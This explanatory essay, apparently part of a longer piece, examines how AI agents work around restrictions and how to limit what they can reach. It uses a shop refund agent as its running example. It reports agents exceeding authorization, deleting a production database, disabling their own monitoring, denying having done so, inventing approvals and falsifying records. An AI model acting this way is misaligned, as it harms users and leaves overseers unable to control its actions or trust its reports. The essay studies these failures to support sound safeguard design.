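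The shop can check its manager the same way. Once a month, the owner could add a fake request to the approval queue, such as a $700 refund on an order already refunded in full, with the payment disabled. If the manager approves it, Rule 2 isn't protecting the shop, even if the approver column is filled in for every refund. The owner could then raise the limit up to which the gate approves routine refunds on its own, and send the manager only the few that need a decision, each with the order's payment history and the customer's complaint attached.

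## Agents that work around the rules

The refund agent could face the clerk's Saturday evening problem, in which an impatient customer returns a faulty $900 laptop and the gate refuses refunds above $500 without a manager's approval. The agent would have much the same choices as the clerk. It could ask for an override and wait, pay by a route that the gate doesn't cover, or record an approval that no manager gave. If it could edit the gate's code, it could also loosen the rule. Agents have now done versions of all four, though researchers know much less about how often this happens with agents than with nurses.

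### One run in five

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed what a user has authorized. The researchers collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and turned each into a task with an instruction, a test for completion and a list of unauthorized actions. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but posting there from the user's account is unauthorized. The researchers expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent.

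The researchers tested four models at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent). They ran each combination once, for a total of 286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 runs. A run counted as overstepping if the agent took at least one action on the list, whether or not it finished the job. Another AI model judged the runs, and a person who labelled 100 of them agreed with it on 97.

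The agents took unauthorized actions in 19.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness at high effort had the lowest rate, 10.5%, and GLM 5.3 in the same harness at the same effort had the highest, 26.6%. Runs that completed the task contained unauthorized actions about as often as runs overall (19.1%). The overall rate was also nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high reasoning effort (19.1%).

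Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of tasks that differed in one respect:

| Version of the task | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM 5.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstepping does direct harm | 16.3% | 16.1% | 21.4% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Overstepping does no direct harm | 16.8% | 16.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 20.8% |
| An attacker has planted instructions | 17.2% | 11.7% | 24.9% | 16.5% | 17.6% |
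| Ordinary pressure, no attacker | 25.1% | 18.4% | 28.7% | 21.6% | 23.5% |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, except for Gemini. The difference between the last two rows is probably real (p = 0.002). SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) lists some of the ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or something out of bounds right next to the task. A filter for planted text would find nothing suspicious in these runs.

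The researchers built their tasks from situations in which agents had already overstepped, so the paper goes too far when it concludes that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. On the other hand, the count leaves out any unauthorized action that wasn't on a task's list.

Most of these runs also don't show workarounds in the strict sense. The test environment deliberately let agents take unauthorized actions, and the simulated user explained the limits only if the agent asked. The 19.2% therefore measures how well agents keep to limits that exist only in words, not how often they get past a barrier.

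Anthropic's monitoring suggests that agents get past restrictions much less often in general use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the company's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a rate of less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one response from the model, and a task can take dozens. If the chance were 0.01% per response, a task with 50 responses would have about a 0.5% chance of at least one case. That is still far below 19.2%, but the monitor covered a different model, counted a narrower kind of behavior and could miss cases.

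User complaints give a rough idea of which agent failures are more common. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted failures that users had reported and found 498 in which the agent went beyond the task, 276 in which it did something consequential without asking, and 88 in which it bypassed or disabled a safety or security control. Only 81 complaints were about agents that asked when they didn't need to. Bypassed controls may be underrepresented because users can't report the ones they don't notice.

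### Finding another way instead of stopping

The examples in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) are closer to what the nurses did. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The examples fall into four groups: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

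Anthropic judged the practical effects minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A published set of examples can't show how often workarounds happen, but the last two groups meet the strict definition of one, because the agent used another path to reach what a restriction had denied it.

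OpenAI's two cases from October 2026 are more like a clerk loosening the rule. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent working on a repair on October 3 disabled automatic alerts to the company's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the chat history, and it took that as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on October 6, an agent moving a program removed its monitoring to make the program match a reference version, then told the user it hadn't removed the monitor.

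OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent takes its assigned job too far without aiming to escape oversight. Both agents had stretched an ordinary instruction. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that OpenAI didn't rate the incidents among its most severe.

Other details fit that reading less well. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so they hadn't overlooked them. Over-persistence might explain why an agent removed a monitor to match another program, but not why it later denied doing so, unless it had lost track of its own actions. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. The company said it had no satisfying explanation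 yet and was developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

One such test could give agents two components that obstruct a task equally, only one of which is a monitor. Removing the monitor more often would suggest evasion, while over-persistence would be the better explanation if agents removed both equally often.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about an earlier set of OpenAI disclosures, objected to treating such behavior as a practical nuisance. He argued that getting around restrictions to finish a job, when the user obviously wouldn't want that, is the most classic alignment failure of all. The two readings differ less than they seem to, because an agent can be trying only to finish its job and still be dangerous. The shop is missing a monitor under either reading.

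### Approvals that nobody gave

Agents can satisfy a check with a false statement, much as nurses sometimes satisfied the software with a false scan. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested four fairly small open models in situations where they needed confirmation before acting. It counted a violation only if the agent had already read the fact that made the action wrong.

| Model | Runs with a violation | False reports among those after a violation |
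|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 13% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5% | 7% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 3% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2% | 46% |

Gemma broke the rule most often but usually reported it accurately. Muse rarely broke it, but when it did, it mostly gave a false account. If every violation led to a report, Muse gave a false one in about 2% of all runs and Gemma in less than 1%. The high percentages for Muse and Qwen are based on fewer violations, so they are less certain.

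False reports were especially common when an agent had asked for permission only after acting. When the researchers inserted a true log of the agent's actions before it wrote its report, the rate in these cases fell only from 80% to 71%, so forgetting can't explain most of the false reports.

Leading models on τ²-bench invented the authorization first and then made the forbidden change. In the shop, such an agent would write "the customer has confirmed" and then request the refund. A gate that relied on the agent's statement would let the refund through. Yu and colleagues' gate would block it because it ignores the model's own claims, but Agent-C's `action_confirmed` tool has no such protection.

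Agents can falsify other records. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog include agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. The case studies are meant as concrete examples for developers to measure and guard against, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

Hospital staff often entered false data when they were short of time, and a performance target might put similar pressure on an agent. Suppose the owner instructs the refund agent to close 95% of complaints within 24 hours, and the refund tool requires a fault code. The owner could run the same complaints with and without the target, then compare each code with what the customer wrote. If the agent invented more codes when it had the target, the owner would know that the field is unreliable when the agent is under pressure. Counting completed fields would not reveal this, because the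 count would include invented codes.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, the company's founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent had been working in staging, a separate copy of the system for tests, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses at Railway, the company that hosted its data. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave a different account of some of the limits:

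| Limit | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Cursor's prompt and the project's own rules both told the agent to avoid destructive actions | Doesn't discuss them |
| Permissions of the token | Every token could do anything | Narrower tokens existed, but this one had the widest access |
| Confirmation or delay | None | A 48-hour undo period on the website's dashboard, but none for requests sent by software |
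| Backups | In the same volume as the data, so the agent deleted them too | Railway also kept copies off-site |

In both accounts, nothing blocked the agent's access to the data once it held the token. The accounts differ most on the token itself. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access. But most of the narrower tokens he listed limit where a token works, for example to one project, and not which operations it permits. Much of Crane's complaint therefore still holds, because even a token limited to one project might have let the agent delete that project's data.

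When Crane wrote the post, Railway had not yet found a way to recover the data, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Railway then restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

The written instructions are harder to assess. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had violated every principle it was given. A model produces such a reply after the event, from the conversation, so the reply isn't a record of why the agent acted, though Crane treated it as a confession. SmarterArticles reports that in the email case, Yue's agent said it remembered the instruction, although Yue thought compaction had removed it.

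The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted also prohibits destructive *git* commands, which change a project's code history, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so a gate that enforced the rule's exact words would have allowed the deletion, even though it clearly went against the rule's purpose.

PocketOS is an imperfect example of a workaround. The agent did use a token meant for another job to get past an obstacle, but no one had told it not to. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it deleted the production data because it was mistaken about what the volume contained.

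### How agents differ from nurses

Nurses and agents both seem to be trying to get the job done. Koppel and colleagues found no malice among the hospital staff. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the real internet. The recurring problems Anthropic found were that Claude tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of its task. A nurse may skip a scan to reach the next patient or finish a shift, but an agent has no such reason to take a shortcut.

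Speed matters more when an agent works around a rule than when a person does. A nurse's shortcut affects one dose, and a colleague may notice it, but PocketOS lost its database before anyone could have read a warning.

Agents also make more attempts. Suppose a restriction has gaps, and each new approach has a 2% chance of finding one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success after *n* of them is

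1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of getting past a rule, a clerk who tries twice has a 4% chance of succeeding at least once, and an agent that tries 40 times has a 55% chance. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort reached the 35-step limit in 22% of its runs. In one of those runs, the user had asked for a sales target stored in the agent's workspace, but the agent searched other folders and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps.

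A company also runs the same agent many times. If the agent takes a forbidden route in one complaint out of 1,000, a shop with 150 complaints a day will see it about once a week. The rate can be much higher when the task encourages such behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs in security tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The task was to break into a simulated network, with the usual safeguards off, so the result is weak evidence about how agents handle refunds.

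People probably have more local knowledge than agents. Abdelwahab argues that a person knows the difference between production and staging even when the software treats them the same, while an agent often doesn't. Railway had a commercial reason to emphasize the agent's part, but the agent's guess about staging fits this explanation. The OpenAI cases fit it less well, because those agents had considered whether the monitoring should stay. People also don't always follow rules they understand, and many nurses who worked around wristband scanning knew why it was required.

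The risk of losing a job can deter a nurse from forging a check, but an agent doesn't face that risk. An agent might still be more careful when other people could get hurt, but in the paired tasks, direct harm lowered overstepping by only three percentage points, which could be chance.

The last difference is whether they report the obstacle. The official override prompted nurses for a reason, which could show the hospital what was getting in their way. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs, ranging from 8.3% for Gemini to 45.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. After adjustment for model, harness, effort and field, consulting was associated with about 40% lower odds of overstepping. Part of this association is almost automatic, because the simulated user refused any unauthorized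 action an agent proposed. The agents that consulted the user may also have been more cautious to begin with.

Van der Veen and colleagues found workarounds in most of the doses they observed, so hospital staff don't reliably stop when they hit a problem. Abdelwahab is therefore too generous to people in contrasting a person who makes a mistake, stops and asks for help with an agent that keeps going and may make things worse. But a nurse who reports every dead battery loses time with patients, whereas an agent can report every refusal in a second. Whether it does depends largely on how developers build it.

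### Limiting what the agent can reach

A rule against a named action blocks only the methods its author thought of, and users often don't know which methods are available to an agent. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, asked an agent to find the cause of an unwanted scrollbar and then left the room. The agent opened web browsers and inspected the page in them. Willison hadn't told it to use a browser and was fairly sure it couldn't control one that way. The agent did no harm, but Willison could not have written a rule against a method that seemed impossible.

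A limit on credentials works differently. Let *K* be all the credentials that an agent can find, and let *P(k)* be everything that credential *k* permits. If the systems it contacts check credentials correctly, the agent can do nothing outside

⋃ *P(k)*, taken over every *k* in *K*,

whichever tools it uses and however many times it tries. If no credential in *K* can delete the database, every route to deleting it fails, including those nobody listed.

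The set contains every credential the agent can find, even those nobody meant it to have. PocketOS had a token for web addresses in an unrelated file, and the token turned out to permit far more. An owner who wants to know what an agent can do should therefore use the agent's own account to search the machine for credentials, then check what each one permits.

The shop owner could give the refund agent its own database account, with a constraint that limits its refunds to a total of $500 per order. A manager would use another account for larger refunds. The agent then couldn't refund the laptop in two payments of $450, because the second would bring the total to $900. Payments need a limit too, because an agent that can reach the card company directly could send refunds without recording them in the refunds table. If the agent's payment account holds $2,000 and isn't refilled until the next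 day, the shop can't lose more than $2,000 through that account in a day.

Railway's undo period did not apply to the agent's deletion because it covered only one route. The dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours, but the agent sent its request directly to Railway's software interface, where deletions took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay there too. Such a delay is especially useful when an agent's job requires a dangerous permission, such as deleting emails to tidy an inbox.

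Monitoring needs the same protection. Both OpenAI agents could change the monitoring while doing routine work on the code. If the alerts run under an account that the agent can't change, it can't switch them off by interpreting an instruction about chat messages too broadly.

Limits on an agent's reach often fail because someone set them up wrongly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tools, which wall off a test from other systems, to reach outside resources it wasn't supposed to. The company did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise of an outside system. The four break-ins during the earlier security tests also began with a misconfiguration. Anthropic now uses a classifier, a program that sorts actions into types, to detect unexpected internet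 access and attempts to probe or escape the test environment. The classifier blocks any call it flags before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The shop could test its own setup by using the agent's account to attempt a $600 refund and a deletion in a copy of its systems with payments disabled.

Access limits are also too coarse for many rules. An agent allowed to spend $500 on an order can still refund a toaster that works. An agent that can post on a forum may post something the user would never have approved, though read-only access would prevent that if the user only wanted an answer looked up. The shop therefore still needs rules about particular actions, and writing them in terms of consequences makes them less dependent on tool names. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used four categories of consequence: spending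 money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. A rule that every payment above $500 needs a manager's approval still covers a refund tool that has been renamed, as long as the software recognizes the refund as a payment. Five of the 18 actions in that experiment fit none of the four categories and ran automatically, so protection also depends on which categories are chosen.

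The agent also needs a permitted alternative when a limit stops it. LeanGuard's explained refusals led agents to repeat refused calls less often. The shop could add a tool that sends the refusal, the order number and the customer's complaint to whoever can decide. On Saturday evening, the agent would use it to add the laptop complaint to the manager's queue, then tell the customer to expect an answer on Monday. The shop would still miss its 24-hour deadline, but the owner would have a record of how often it misses deadlines because the manager is off for the weekend.
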